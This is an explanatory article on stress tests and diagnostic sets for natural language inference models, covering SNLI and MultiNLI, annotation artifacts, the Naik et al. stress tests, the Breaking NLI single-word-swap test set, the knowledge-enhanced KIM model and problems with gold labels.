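# Stress tests and diagnostic sets for natural language inference models

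## The entailment task, its benchmarks and what a stress test is

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model receives a premise, which it must take as true, and a hypothesis, and outputs one of three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the matter open. Older work calls the task recognizing textual entailment. In 2018, several research groups found that models with good scores on the standard NLI benchmarks failed on much simpler sentence pairs when the answer depended on an antonym or a number, or when an irrelevant phrase was added to the end of one sentence.

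Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labeled entailment because it follows from the premise. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs can't run and sit at the same time.

The task attracted people who wanted to measure language understanding in general. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that it isolates the extraction of meaning from the other hard parts of language processing, such as generating text. To get the label right, a model has to handle quantifiers, tense, belief, modality and words that refer back to other words. If that argument holds, a high score is evidence of understanding.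 The 2018 test sets check whether it is.

### SNLI and MultiNLI

The three dog examples come from the instructions for workers writing the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), introduced by Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Earlier hand-labelled entailment sets held fewer than a thousand examples each, far too few to train a neural network. Bowman and colleagues reached 570,152 pairs by paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to write half of each pair. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise and each new caption a hypothesis, with the label the worker had been aiming for.

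For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people then each chose a label. A label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, which the dataset counts as correct. All five people agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% had no majority. A small part of what counts as model error is therefore disagreement among people.

Any such labelling scheme has to specify whether the two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they report the same sinking, and are neutral if they may report different ones. Bowman and colleagues chose to treat both sentences as describing one scene. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) gives the example of "The president visited Alabama" and "The president visited Mississippi", which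 contradict each other under this convention. Presidents do visit both states, and the pair would have been labelled neutral in the older entailment sets.

The convention that both sentences describe the same event suits photo captions, where two mentions of a dog usually refer to the same dog. It can give odd results elsewhere. Bowman and colleagues concede that, applied strictly, it makes a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradict one about someone's lunch. Several of the 2018 tests also depend on this convention, because they produce contradictions by swapping one word for an incompatible one. Many of those pairs would be neutral if the sentences could describe different events.

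MultiNLI, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, uses the same writing procedure as SNLI but different premises. Williams and colleagues drew the premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government documents, and collected 433,000 pairs. Only five genres appear in the training data; the "matched" test set covers those five, and the "mismatched" set covers the rest. Premises are longer than in SNLI (22.3 words on average against 14.1), and the corpus is much harder for models. Trained on each corpus separately, ESIM, one of the best models of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI and 72.3% on matched MultiNLI. Judging by annotator agreement, MultiNLI is no harder for people. Individual annotators chose the gold label 88.7% of the time, against 89.0% for SNLI, even though Williams and colleagues had expected the same-event question to be difficult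 in abstract prose. Both corpora are still used; *Lost in Inference* (2024) examines their use in evaluating large language models.

These scores measure in-distribution accuracy, the share of correct answers on test examples collected in the same way as the training examples. This is true even of the mismatched set, which has new topics and styles, because crowd workers wrote its hypotheses under much the same instructions and the hypotheses therefore reflect the same writing habits.

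The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses followed patterns that often gave away the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It found the right label for 67.0% of SNLI and for 53.9% and 52.3% of the two MultiNLI test sets. Always choosing the most common label would get about 35% right. To write a false sentence, workers often used "nobody", "no" or "never". For a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and for a neutral one, they added a purpose or a cause. The dog examples in the SNLI instructions already contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, and may have prompted workers to use these patterns. Language models leave similar patterns when they write the pairs. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large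 Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on such pairs.

### Three families of models

A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector separately and then compares the two vectors. In the versions that Williams and colleagues used as baselines, the network starts from pretrained word vectors and combines them into one vector *u* for the premise and one vector *v* for the hypothesis. A small classifier then receives both vectors together with their difference and their entry-by-entry product,

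[*u*; *v*; *u* − *v*; *u* ⊙ *v*],

and outputs a probability for each label. The simplest way to combine the words is to add up their vectors, which throws away word order. Most stronger encoders use a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the sentence in both directions. Either way, the difference between "love" and "hate" has to survive compression into a single vector before the classifier can make any use of it.

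Cross-sentence attention models drop that restriction and align the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis before predicting a label. The decomposable attention model relies almost entirely on this alignment. It softly matches words across the pair, compares the matched words and combines the comparisons to predict the label. ESIM similarly aligns the states of a BiLSTM.

Pretrained transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa learn from large amounts of raw text before they train on NLI. They came after most of the 2018 test sets and raised benchmark accuracy substantially. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports about 86% on MultiNLI for both models.

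A 2017 competition on MultiNLI, described in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017), drew particular interest to sentence encoders. The rules required systems to represent each sentence as a fixed-length vector and banned attention between the two sentences. The organisers wanted to compare how well systems represent a sentence on its own, and they reasoned that attention models differ mainly in how they align sentences. The best single system reached 74.5% on the matched test set.

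### Targeted tests before 2018

The idea of testing inference one phenomenon at a time long predates these corpora. *Using the Framework* (Cooper, Crouch and colleagues, 1996) presented a test suite for judging the inferential competence of language systems and semantic theories. It is known as FraCaS, after the project that produced it. In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, MacCartney later converted its 346 problems to a machine-readable format and rewrote the original yes-or-no questions as hypotheses. The set covers nine topics, from quantifiers (80 problems) and temporal reference (75) to verbs (8).

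The set's strength is that it contrasts similar problems with different answers. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails "Some delegates finished the survey". "No delegate finished the report on time" does not entail "No delegate finished the report", because someone may have finished late. A system that has learned only that deleting words preserves truth gets the first problem right and the second wrong. The set's obvious weakness is its small size, since eight problems about verbs are too few to support much of a conclusion about them.

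Nangia and colleagues took an easier approach, tagging 1,000 MultiNLI development examples for negation, antonyms, conditionals, quantifiers and other features, and reporting accuracy for each tag. The systems performed fairly evenly across the tags, which the organisers took as a sign that the learned representations weren't tied to particular constructions. That interpretation has not held up. The tagged sentences came from the same crowd workers as the rest and contained the same word cues, and one pair could carry several tags.

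The more direct inspiration came from reading comprehension, where a system answers questions about a paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of each paragraph in SQuAD, a large question-answering dataset. To write it, they changed the key words of the question, invented an answer to the altered question, turned the two into a statement and had crowd workers fix the grammar. One question asked for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence gave the jersey number of a made-up quarterback in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a strong system changed its answer from John Elway to the made-up quarterback.

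Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers, fell from 75% to 36%. This slightly overstates the effect, because the procedure tried several candidate sentences on each system and kept the most harmful one. With a single sentence picked at random, one leading system's score still fell from 80.0 to 46.9, while the human score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

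Jia and Liang called the weakness overstability. Changes that altered the meaning had too little effect on the reading systems' output, and the systems could not tell a sentence that answered the question from one that only shared words with it. Image classifiers were known to have the opposite problem, oversensitivity, in which a change that no human can see flips the output.

### The error analysis of 2018

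Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, wanted something similar for NLI but could not simply copy the method. Adding a sentence to a long paragraph does not change the answer to a question, but adding a claim in NLI can change the relation between premise and hypothesis, and with it the correct label. A drop in score after such an edit also does not show which ability is missing. They therefore borrowed the idea of a stress test from engineers, who push a system beyond its normal operating conditions to find out where it breaks. In NLI, a stress test is a set of examples, usually built by rule, that targets one suspected weakness.

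Naik et al. (2018) chose which weaknesses to test by analysing real mistakes. They sampled 100 pairs misclassified by the winning single system of the 2017 competition, a sentence encoder by Nie and Bansal, and sorted them by apparent cause. They report each cause's share of the errors for both the matched and the mismatched development sets.

| Apparent cause | What went wrong | Matched | Mismatched | Resulting test |
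|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Many shared words led to "entailment", very few to "neutral" | 29% | 28% | Word overlap |
| Negation | "No" or "not" led to "contradiction" | 13% | 12% | Negation |
| Real-world knowledge | The label depends on facts outside the text | 12% | 14% | None |
| Ambiguity | The right label is unclear even to people | 6% | 8% | None |
| Antonymy | The model missed a contradiction between opposites | 5% | 4% | Antonymy |
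| Numerical reasoning | The model mishandled numbers or quantifiers | 4% | 4% | Numerical reasoning |
| Length mismatch | The premise is much longer than the hypothesis | 3% | 6% | Length mismatch |
| Grammaticality | Misspelled or ungrammatical text | 3% | 4% | Spelling errors |
| Unknown | No visible cause | 26% | 20% | None |

In one antonymy example, the premise is "'Have her show it,' said Thorn" and the hypothesis is "Thorn told her to hide it." The model predicted "entailment". In a word-overlap example, the premise is a question about whether something could result in a decline in postal volumes, and the hypothesis is that there may not be a decline. The model again predicted "entailment", but the gold label is "neutral".

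The analysis is a sensible way to pick targets, but it shouldn't be used for more than that. The matched shares add up to 101%, presumably because of a small mistake. A category with four examples out of a hundred could have a true share anywhere from about 1% to 10%, so the order of the smaller categories means little. The larger problem is that Naik and colleagues looked only at errors. They found misleading word overlap in 29% of them, but a sample of errors can't show how many correct answers involve just as much overlap. They also diagnosed word overlap by looking at each pair, and didn't change the overlap to see whether the answer changed. The stress tests later did roughly that. About a quarter of the matched errors had no diagnosis.

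### Six tests and six models

The six categories that became tests cover 57% of the matched errors. Naik and colleagues left out real-world knowledge because they saw no easy way to generate such examples without human writers, ambiguity because no model can fairly be expected to resolve it, and the unknown cases because they don't point to a particular phenomenon. They grouped the six tests into three classes.

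- **Competence tests** require a piece of reasoning: recognising antonyms, and comparing quantities.
- **Distraction tests** add irrelevant words to a MultiNLI pair and leave its label unchanged. The word-overlap, negation and length-mismatch tests belong here, and they differ in which words they add and where.
- **The noise test** misspells one word of the hypothesis.

The distraction categories account for 45% of the matched errors and the two competence categories for only 9%, even though the competence tests look most like tests of understanding. A category's share of the errors is not a measure of its importance to the argument.

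The suite went to four published sentence encoders and two simple baselines. On the ordinary MultiNLI development sets they scored as follows.

| Model | Design | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | Stacked BiLSTMs with shortcut connections | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Stacked BiLSTMs, character-level word vectors, attention within each sentence | 73.7% | 72.8% |
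| Balazs and colleagues | One BiLSTM layer, averaging, attention within each sentence | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| InferSent (Conneau and colleagues) | One BiLSTM layer, keeping the maximum of each vector entry | 70.3% | 70.6% |
| BiLSTM baseline | Plain BiLSTM | 70.2% | 70.8% |
| CBOW baseline | Word vectors without word order | 63.5% | 64.2% |

The best matched score is only four points above the BiLSTM baseline, and a model with no access to word order scores within eleven points of the best. The benchmark hardly separates these systems, which is one practical reason to want other tests. None of the six systems uses attention between premise and hypothesis, so the suite's 2018 results cover sentence encoders but not the second family.

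### Chance level and the constant answer

Readers need two reference scores to interpret any of the results, and the two are easy to confuse. Chance level is the expected score of uniform random guessing, which is 33% with three labels, whatever the mix of gold labels. The constant-answer score is what a model gets by always giving the same label, and it equals the share of test examples with that label.

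On MultiNLI, always choosing the most frequent label scores only slightly better than random guessing. Williams and colleagues report that the most frequent label makes up 36.5% of the matched test set and 35.6% of the mismatched one. The gap can be much larger on special-purpose tests. Always answering "yes" scores 52% on FraCaS. In the test set of Glockner and colleagues, 7,164 of 8,193 pairs are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" scores 87%. The antonym stress test contains only contradictions, so that answer scores 100% and always giving either of the other two labels scores zero.

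A model with no relevant information would score about 33% on a balanced three-label test. On a test of 1,500 pairs, random guessing scores between about 31% and 36% nineteen times out of twenty, so chance does not explain a score of around 10%, which several models got on antonyms. Some regularity in the pairs leads these models away from the gold label. Replacing each answer from a model that scores 10% with one of the other two labels, picked at random, would raise the expected score to 45%.

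Such a score can't identify the regularity by itself. Suppose one model always outputs "entailment" and another does so whenever the two sentences share nearly all their words. Both score zero on a test made of contradictory sentence pairs that differ by one word. Telling the models apart requires a record of which wrong label each one gave, as well as other pairs with low overlap.

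## Replacing a single word: the Breaking NLI test set

Breaking NLI, a test set by Glockner and colleagues, is a very simple inference test. They took sentences from a model's training data, changed one word in each, and tested whether the model could identify how the change affected the meaning. For example, "A little girl is very sad" entails "A little girl is very unhappy", while "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar". The two sentences in each pair are otherwise nearly identical, so the label depends on how the old word relates to the new one.

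### Building the pairs

All premises come from SNLI's training set. For each premise, Glockner and colleagues generated several hypotheses by replacing one word, allowing short noun phrases such as "electric guitar" and small corrections to articles and prepositions. To produce an entailment, they used a synonym or a hypernym, which is a more general term ("wine" is a hypernym of "champagne"). To produce a contradiction, they used an antonym or a co-hyponym, which is another term with the same hypernym. They tried to pick co-hyponyms that exclude each other, such as "Mexico" and "Peru". They did not aim for neutral pairs, but a few turned up. For example, replacing "wine" with "champagne" in "A couple drinking wine" gives a neutral pair, because the wine may or may not be champagne.

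The replacement words came from websites for learners of English. Each occurs in SNLI's training set and has a pretrained word vector, so unseen words can't explain a model's errors. Some are rare in the training set, though. "Portugal" occurs in one training example and "man" in 248,051, while the median word occurs in about 150.

Some antonym pairs came from WordNet, a hand-built database that links English words by relations such as synonymy and hypernymy. The team kept only pairs whose words were the same part of speech and had similar vectors in GloVe, a widely used collection of pretrained word vectors. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Requiring a minimum similarity keeps pairs whose words belong to the same topic and can replace each other in a sentence. For countries and nationalities, the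 team chose places with a geographic or cultural link, such as Japan and China, or Argentina and Spain.

Another filter removed nonsensical sentences, such as those made by replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. The team discarded any hypothesis in which the new word formed a two-word sequence that appeared fewer than ten times in Wikipedia.

Three crowd workers then answered three yes/no questions about each remaining pair:

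1. Do the two sentences describe the same event?
2. Does the hypothesis add information to the premise?
3. Is the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical?

A single "yes" to the third question removed the pair. A "no" to the first gave the label "contradiction". If the events matched, the label was "neutral" when the hypothesis added information and "entailment" when it did not. The majority vote became the gold label.

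This left 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's test set, so the new pairs are easier for people.

The agreement statistics are compatible with that estimate, even though Fleiss' kappa is lower on the new set (0.61) than on SNLI (0.67). Kappa corrects for chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Chance agreement is high when nearly all pairs share a label. If workers gave labels in the proportions of the gold labels, two of them would agree by chance 78% of the time on the new set and about a third of the time on SNLI. The kappas then correspond to raw agreement of roughly 91% on the new set and 78% on SNLI. Kappa is also much higher for entailment (0.90) than for contradiction (0.61), which suggests that workers mostly disagreed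 over whether a pair was a contradiction or neutral, and rarely over whether it was an entailment.

### Scores

Glockner and colleagues tested the decomposable attention model, ESIM, and Nie and Bansal's residual sentence encoder from the 2017 competition. They trained each model on SNLI alone, on SNLI plus MultiNLI, and on SNLI plus SciTail, a set of 27,026 pairs made from science exam questions.

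| Model | Training data | SNLI test set | Breaking NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 84.9% | 65.8% |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 85.0% | 49.0% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 86.3% | 74.9% |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 88.3% | 67.7% |
| Residual encoder | SNLI | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 84.6% | 68.2% |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 85.0% | 60.1% |
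| KIM (ESIM with WordNet features) | SNLI | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet rule | None | – | 85.8% |

When trained only on SNLI, the first three models lose between 22 and 33 points. Adding MultiNLI recovers 6 to 14 points, even though it barely changes the SNLI scores or slightly lowers them. Adding SciTail has little effect. Glockner and colleagues attribute this to differences between the datasets. It seems especially relevant that SciTail has only entailment and neutral pairs, since most of the test pairs are contradictions.

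The scores vary enormously from one kind of word to another. These are some of the fourteen categories, with the neural models trained on SNLI alone:

| Category | Example | Pairs | WordNet rule | KIM | ESIM | Residual encoder | Decomposable attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | red / blue | 699 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| Antonyms | loves / dislikes | 1,147 | 95.5% | 86.5% | 70.4% | 58.2% | 41.6% |
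| Cardinals | five / seven | 759 | 98.6% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 53.1% | 53.5% |
| Nationalities | Greek / Italian | 755 | 78.5% | 73.5% | 35.9% | 70.9% | 37.5% |
| Countries | Mexico / Peru | 613 | 100.0% | 70.8% | 25.4% | 66.2% | 15.2% |
| Ordinals | fifth / 16th | 663 | 40.7% | 56.6% | 21.0% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Planets | Mars / Venus | 60 | 100.0% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 31.7% |
| Synonyms | happy / joyful | 894 | 70.5% | 92.1% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 97.5% |

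ESIM is nearly perfect on colours, which are very common in photo captions, but gets only two of the sixty planet pairs right. Its best category is synonyms, though this may not reflect word knowledge, because a model that outputs "entailment" whenever two sentences share almost all their words would do very well on synonyms without recognising any. Glockner and colleagues favour this explanation, so they analyse only the contradictions further.

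### Why similar vectors cause errors

The low scores on ordinals, countries and nationalities suggested that the word vectors might be the cause. To investigate, the Breaking NLI paper groups the decomposable attention model's results on contradictions by the cosine similarity between the original word and its replacement.

| Cosine similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 46.2% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 42.3% |
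| 0.7–0.8 | 37.5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 29.7% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20.2% |

The trend arises because methods like GloVe learn a word's vector from the words that occur near it in large amounts of text. Words that appear in the same contexts therefore get similar vectors, whether they mean the same thing or exclude each other. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest GloVe neighbours of a few words. The three closest to "east" are "west", "north" and "south". The neighbours of "expensive" include both "pricey" and "inexpensive", and the closest to "British" is "American".

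Suppose a premise mentions a British man and the hypothesis is the same sentence with "American" in place of "British". The decomposable attention model matches "British" with "American" because their word vectors are similar, and it matches every other word with itself. The difference between the vectors for "British" and "American" is small, as it would be for true synonyms, and all the other differences are close to zero. Unless the comparison step has learned during training what that particular small difference means, the model will tend to predict entailment. It is especially prone to this error because its word vectors stay fixed during training, while ESIM and the residual encoder adjust theirs.

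The analysis shows only a correlation, and similarity can't be the whole explanation. Colour words also appear in much the same contexts as each other, yet the decomposable attention model, which uses fixed vectors, gets 85.0% of the colour pairs right. The team also favoured the kind of pair on which this model does worst, by requiring WordNet antonyms to have similar vectors and by choosing related countries. This is fair in a test of word meaning, since telling Japan from China is part of knowing what the words mean, but the overall score therefore depends on the mix of pairs.

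### Learning contradictions one pair at a time

The colour words have an advantage in training. Glockner and colleagues counted how many SNLI contradictions have the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis, then grouped ESIM's results by that count.

| Training contradictions with the pair | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

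A worker asked to write something false about a caption that mentions a red shirt may well write that the shirt is blue. Each such example in the training data pushes ESIM to output "contradiction" when it compares "red" and "blue", partly by changing the two words' vectors. After enough examples, ESIM reliably recognizes the contradiction between them in new sentences. "Wheat" and "corn" are rarely or never contrasted this way in the training data, and ESIM labels a pair about a person in a wheat field and a person in a corn field as an entailment.

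A model needs only a few training examples of any one word pair, since accuracy is already 91.4% for pairs with five to nine examples. But fifty country names form 1,225 pairs, and a model that learns each pair separately needs examples of all of them. A person or a database needs only fifty facts of the form "Peru is a country", plus the rule that one place can't be two countries. This is why Glockner and colleagues call explicit training examples a very inefficient source of word knowledge. It may also explain the gain from MultiNLI, which adds several hundred thousand sentence pairs and with them new combinations of words.

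Frequent pairs also tend to consist of frequent words, which have better-trained vectors, and the grouping doesn't separate the effect of pair frequency from that of word frequency. A controlled experiment would add contradictions for some rare pairs to the training data and leave comparable pairs alone.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

If the models lack facts about words, supplying those facts should help. The WordNet rule is the simplest way to do so. It looks up the original word and its replacement and ignores the rest of the sentence. It outputs "entailment" if the two are synonyms or the replacement is more general, "neutral" if the replacement is more specific, and "contradiction" if they are antonyms or share an ancestor no more than two steps up the hierarchy. If WordNet has no relation between the words, the rule outputs none of the three labels. It scores 85.8%, but it cannot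 replace an NLI model because it works only when someone has already identified the changed word.

KIM, the Knowledge-based Inference Model, is a full NLI model with access to the same database. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, built it by adding WordNet features to ESIM. For each premise word *i* and hypothesis word *j*, KIM has a vector *r*<sub>ij</sub> of five numbers:

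- Synonymy, antonymy and co-hyponymy are each 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it doesn't. "Dog" and "wolf" get a 1 for co-hyponymy.
- Hypernymy is 1 − *n*/8, where *n* is the number of steps up the hierarchy from one word to the other. "Dog" to "canid" is one step and gets 0.875, and "dog" to "carnivore" is two steps and gets 0.75. Beyond eight steps the value is 0.
- Hyponymy is the same measure in the opposite direction.

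These numbers enter ESIM in three places. The alignment score for two words is normally the product of their vectors, and KIM adds a bonus to it when WordNet relates them:

*e*<sub>ij</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub> · *b*<sub>j</sub> + λ if *r*<sub>ij</sub> is not all zeros, and *a*<sub>i</sub> · *b*<sub>j</sub> otherwise.

ESIM turns these scores into weights α<sub>ij</sub> and uses them to compare each premise word with the hypothesis words aligned to it. KIM also uses the weighted sum of the relation features, Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub> *r*<sub>ij</sub>, in this comparison. KIM can also give more weight to words with a known relation when it condenses its word-by-word comparisons into a single vector.

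The features help most in the comparison step. With only 0.8% of SNLI's training data, about 4,000 pairs, ESIM scores 62.4% on SNLI. Adding features only to the alignment step raises the score to 66.6%, only to the final step to 63.4%, and only to the comparison step to 70.3%. Adding them to all three gives 72.6%. With 4% of the data or more, only the features in the comparison step significantly improve the score. In the wheat and corn example, the vectors are close enough to suggest a match, but the co-hyponymy feature marks the words as two different cereals, and KIM correctly outputs "contradiction".

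On SNLI's own test set, KIM beats ESIM by only 0.6 points, 88.6% against 88.0% in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. On Breaking NLI, the same WordNet features raise accuracy by 17.9 points. This is fairly strong evidence that the gain on SNLI is small because SNLI seldom requires such knowledge, rather than because KIM uses WordNet poorly. KIM does better than ESIM in thirteen of Breaking NLI's fourteen categories and worse only on synonyms.

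Having the facts in a database doesn't guarantee that a model uses them. The WordNet rule gets all sixty planet pairs right and KIM gets three. Part of the gap may come from KIM's stricter definition of sister terms, which requires the same immediate parent. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*, found that KIM also made some errors because its attention put too little weight on the words that mattered. For example, it missed a swap of "South Korean" for "North Korean", even though WordNet relates "north" and "south". Other errors came from gaps in WordNet, which has no link between "sun-lit" and "moon-lit".

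The test also suits WordNet. Kapanipathi, Thost and colleagues (2019), in *Infusing Knowledge into the Textual Entailment Task Using Graph Convolutional Networks*, point out that WordNet holds exactly the type of information the swaps require, whereas other inferences depend on facts about the world that no dictionary relation covers. Their system uses ConceptNet, a much larger and less tidy collection of general knowledge. It raised the score of one attention model, match-LSTM, from 65.1% to 78.7% on Breaking NLI and left its SNLI score almost unchanged. An earlier system that also used ConceptNet did worse with the added knowledge than without it, scoring 61.1%.

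### Reading the scores label by label

No system that Glockner and colleagues tested, including the two that use WordNet, beats the 87% accuracy that comes from always answering "contradiction". Two sizes of BERT, a pretrained transformer, score 92.2% and 94.2% in Chien and Kalita (2019), *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*. But a model could also raise its score a great deal by answering "contradiction" more often, so overall accuracy means very little here without the results for each label.

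Li and colleagues report results by label for several models trained on SNLI. The table gives the share of examples with each gold label that a model classified correctly, and the overall accuracies can be calculated from those shares.

| Model | Entailment found | Neutral found | Contradiction found | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "contradiction" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 87.4% |
| Always "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12.0% |
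| ESIM | 99.4% | 6.4% | 46.6% | 52.7% |
| KIM | 97.3% | 12.8% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Generalised pooling (sentence encoder) | 99.3% | 2.1% | 27.5% | 36.0% |
| Dynamic self-attention (sentence encoder) | 90.8% | 2.1% | 73.2% | 74.9% |

The table is better evidence for KIM than the overall score. KIM correctly labels far more contradictions than ESIM and scores only two points lower on entailments, so its advantage doesn't come just from predicting a more common label more often. The neutral column covers only 47 pairs, too few for a useful comparison.

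ESIM's errors were mostly contradictions that it labelled "entailment". Only 22.6% of the pairs it gave that label were entailments. Judging from the counts, it missed about 3,800 contradictions and labelled about 3,300 of them "entailment".

The most serious objection to the gold labels is that nearly all the contradictions depend on the same-event convention. Without it, the pair about the saxophone and the electric guitar would be neutral. The workers also seem to have disagreed over this convention, and any judgement of "different events" on their first question became a contradiction. A model that outputs "neutral" on such a pair may therefore have the word meanings right but the convention wrong. But "entailment" is wrong under any convention, since holding a saxophone doesn't entail holding an electric guitar, so the objection applies to at most about 500 of ESIM's 3,800 misses.

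Some labels are inconsistent even under the convention. Li and colleagues cite a premise about a market seller surrounded by onions, eggs, tomatoes, beans "and many other things". Replacing the tomatoes with carrots gives a pair labelled "neutral", while replacing them with pumpkins gives one labelled "contradiction". Since the list is open-ended, the seller could have all of these, so "neutral" looks like the better label for both.

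The entailments have a different weakness. Li and colleagues checked all 982 and found that only 32 run in one direction, as "dog" to "animal" does. The rest are paraphrases, in which each sentence entails the other. The set therefore barely tests whether a model can tell a more general word from a more specific one, even though its design included hypernyms. Li and colleagues also swapped premise and hypothesis in the 32 pairs, which should make a model stop answering "entailment". Accuracy fell by 78 points for KIM but only 25 for ESIM, so ESIM mostly kept its answer. Each pair accounts for about three points, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

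Glockner and colleagues were aware of the skew. They warn against training on the set or using it as a main evaluation, and recommend it as a supplement to SNLI's test set.

### Better sentence encoders, same score

Later in 2018, Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann tested two more sentence encoders on the set in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders*: InferSent and their own HBMP. HBMP stacks three BiLSTM layers, each of which reads the original word vectors again, starting from the previous layer's final state. It scores higher than InferSent on SNLI (86.6% against 84.5%) but slightly lower on Breaking NLI (65.1% against 65.6%).

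InferSent's small lead comes from synonyms, where it scores 99.6% and HBMP 84.5%. Without that category, HBMP leads by about a point. The category results also complicate the idea that comparing words across sentences should help with single-word changes. On countries, InferSent scores 77.2%, HBMP 81.2% and the residual encoder 66.2%, while the two attention models score 25.4% and 15.2%. Similar word vectors may affect the attention models more because these models compare the matched words directly, but nobody tested this. The encoders are no better on ordinals, where InferSent scores 7.4% and HBMP 4.5%.

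Small differences in score are a poor basis for ranking these models, because the same model's score varies between papers. ESIM trained on SNLI scored 65.6% for Glockner and colleagues but, by the arithmetic above, 52.7% for Li and colleagues. HBMP dropped from 65.1% to 60.3% when Kapanipathi and colleagues trained it themselves. Larger gaps are harder to dismiss, such as the one between the sentence encoders with generalised pooling and dynamic self-attention. Their published SNLI scores are within a point of each other, but on Breaking NLI one identifies 27.5% of the contradictions and the other 73.2%.

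## The antonym stress test and the word-swap experiment

A program generated almost all of the antonym test by Naik and colleagues. This took little work, but the labels are less reliable than those in Breaking NLI, where crowd workers checked every pair. The test also has only one gold label, contradiction, which makes its scores hard to interpret. In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) took SNLI pairs containing two related words, one in each sentence, and swapped the two words. Some swaps change the correct label and others don't, so a model can't do well by always keeping its first answer.

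### Building the antonym test

The program processed each premise and hypothesis in MultiNLI's development sets separately and picked out nouns and adjectives to replace. WordNet lists antonyms by meaning, and most common words have several meanings. For example, the opposite of "light" is "dark" for a room and "heavy" for a suitcase. The program therefore first chose a meaning using the Lesk algorithm, which compares the dictionary definition of each meaning with the rest of the sentence and picks the one that shares the most words. This needs no training data, but definitions are short, so one or two incidental matches can determine the choice.

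The program then replaced the noun or adjective with a WordNet antonym of the chosen meaning and paired the edited sentence with the original. This gave 1,561 pairs from the matched development set and 1,734 from the mismatched one, all labelled contradiction. For example, "The call is coming from inside the house!" is paired with "The call is coming from outside the house!" Sometimes the edited sentence is the premise, as in "The biggest nonpayment bankrupted the company", whose hypothesis is the more sensible original about a payment.

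### Label quality

Three annotators judged a sample of the pairs, and at least two of them accepted the contradiction label for 86%. If that rate holds for the whole matched set, about 220 of its 1,561 labels are doubtful. A copy of the suite on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, *stress tests nli*, displays a hundred of the matched pairs, and several kinds of mistake are easy to find among them.

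Some faulty substitutions come from the Lesk step. In a sentence about a woman with "a fabulous face and figure to match", the program replaced "figure" with "ground", which is its opposite only in the psychology of perception. A palace interior that was "very dark" became "very day". In "Arsenic would put poor Emily out of the way", the program replaced "poor" with "rich", although "poor" here expresses pity.

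In other pairs, the program chose a reasonable antonym, but the two sentences don't contradict each other. A study that takes unemployment rates into account can also consider employment rates. Proposals that allow for input from citizens may also allow for input from noncitizens. The contradiction labels on these pairs are wrong even if we assume both sentences describe the same event, because both can be true of it.

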